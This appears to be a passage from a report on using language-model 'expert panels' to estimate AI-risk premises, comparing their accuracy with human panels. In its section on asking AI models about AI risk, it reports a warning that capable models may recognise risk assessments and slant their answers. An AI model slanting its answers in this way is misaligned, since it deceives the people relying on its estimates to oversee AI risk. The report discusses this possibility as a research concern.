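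Splitting the judgment may help models too. *LEAP* (2026), a method unrelated to the panel of the same name, has a model estimate likelihoods separately and then combines them. It raised accuracy for all five models tested compared with asking for the whole forecast at once, but improved the Brier score for only three.

### Simulated expert panels

Forecasting tournaments score AI models on events that either happen or don't. A premise in a risk model often has no such outcome, so researchers have to test AI models indirectly. In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Lorenz and Fritz gave five simulated experts different backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. In the full procedure, these experts go through the usual Delphi rounds.

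The first test used three cybersecurity benchmarks with known results. The researchers hid one AI system's score and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores. The panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were typically wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, while simply predicting the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the systems' names, the panels lost most of their accuracy, evidently because they had been using what they knew about how capable each system was.

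This is much easier than judging most premises about AI, because the panel had about twenty comparable cases. On one benchmark, the worst errors came when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen, which is always the situation when forecasting future AI. The simulated experts' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, containing the true score 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

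The second test compared simulated panels with human ones in three earlier studies.

- **Malware.** SaferAI had asked two groups of cybersecurity experts how likely attackers were to succeed with AI systems of increasing ability. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them, and Opus 4.1 within 13.
- **Ransomware.** The models came close to SaferAI's nine experts on probabilities but not on the numbers of attackers and attacks. (Fritz was also a co-author of SaferAI's report.)
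- **Ice sheets.** The models gave about half the human experts' median rise in sea level for 2050 in the hotter scenario. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Matching one human panel is weak evidence that the models are right when the panels disagree as much as the two malware groups did. Murray and colleagues report the same result from SaferAI's own trials, where simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups. The ice sheet comparison has another weakness, since the models could have read the original study during training.

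SaferAI's larger comparison used five simulated experts based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and multiplying the factors compounds the difference. In the full ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. In Lorenz and Fritz's trial, however, Opus 4.1's estimates of the increase from the most capable systems were higher than the humans', so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

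Giving a model different roles adds little variety to its answers. In the ransomware test, two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same role played by two models differed by 4.8. After the panel read the group summary, the gap between roles fell to 0.5 and the gap between models only to 4.4. A panel of many roles on one model is therefore closer to one judge than to many. Organisers who want real disagreement should use models from several companies.

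Simulated panels were good at finding faults in a questionnaire. The ransomware experts were asked to estimate the average payment by victims who pay. Their instructions gave a baseline payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims pay. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel mistakenly multiplied the two and started from $165,000. After the researchers clarified the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. A rerun costs little, so an organiser could test every premise this way before sending it to specialists.

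### Asking AI models about the risks of AI

Unlike human experts, language models judging the risks of AI share an architecture and much of their training data with the systems they are judging. They may therefore have the same blind spots, as when one copy of a model checks another copy's work. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models may recognise when someone is using them to assess risk, and slant their answers.

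A model trained on Carlsmith's report, its reviews and the arguments about them may also repeat a typical figure from those texts. Ten models trained on the same texts could agree closely without adding any evidence. On a premise such as the fifth, with no benchmark or past cases to check against, organisers could not tell whether the models were repeating a figure or judging well.

The danger is smaller for narrow premises with evidence that people can check, and smaller still if the judging model comes from a different company than the system in question. Policymakers may be less willing to act on a model's estimate than on an equally accurate one from people, which is one reason Jackson and colleagues favour combining the two. Models could first estimate all 63 probabilities in a full network of Carlsmith's premises and identify which ones change the total most. Specialists could then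 judge those few without seeing the models' figures.
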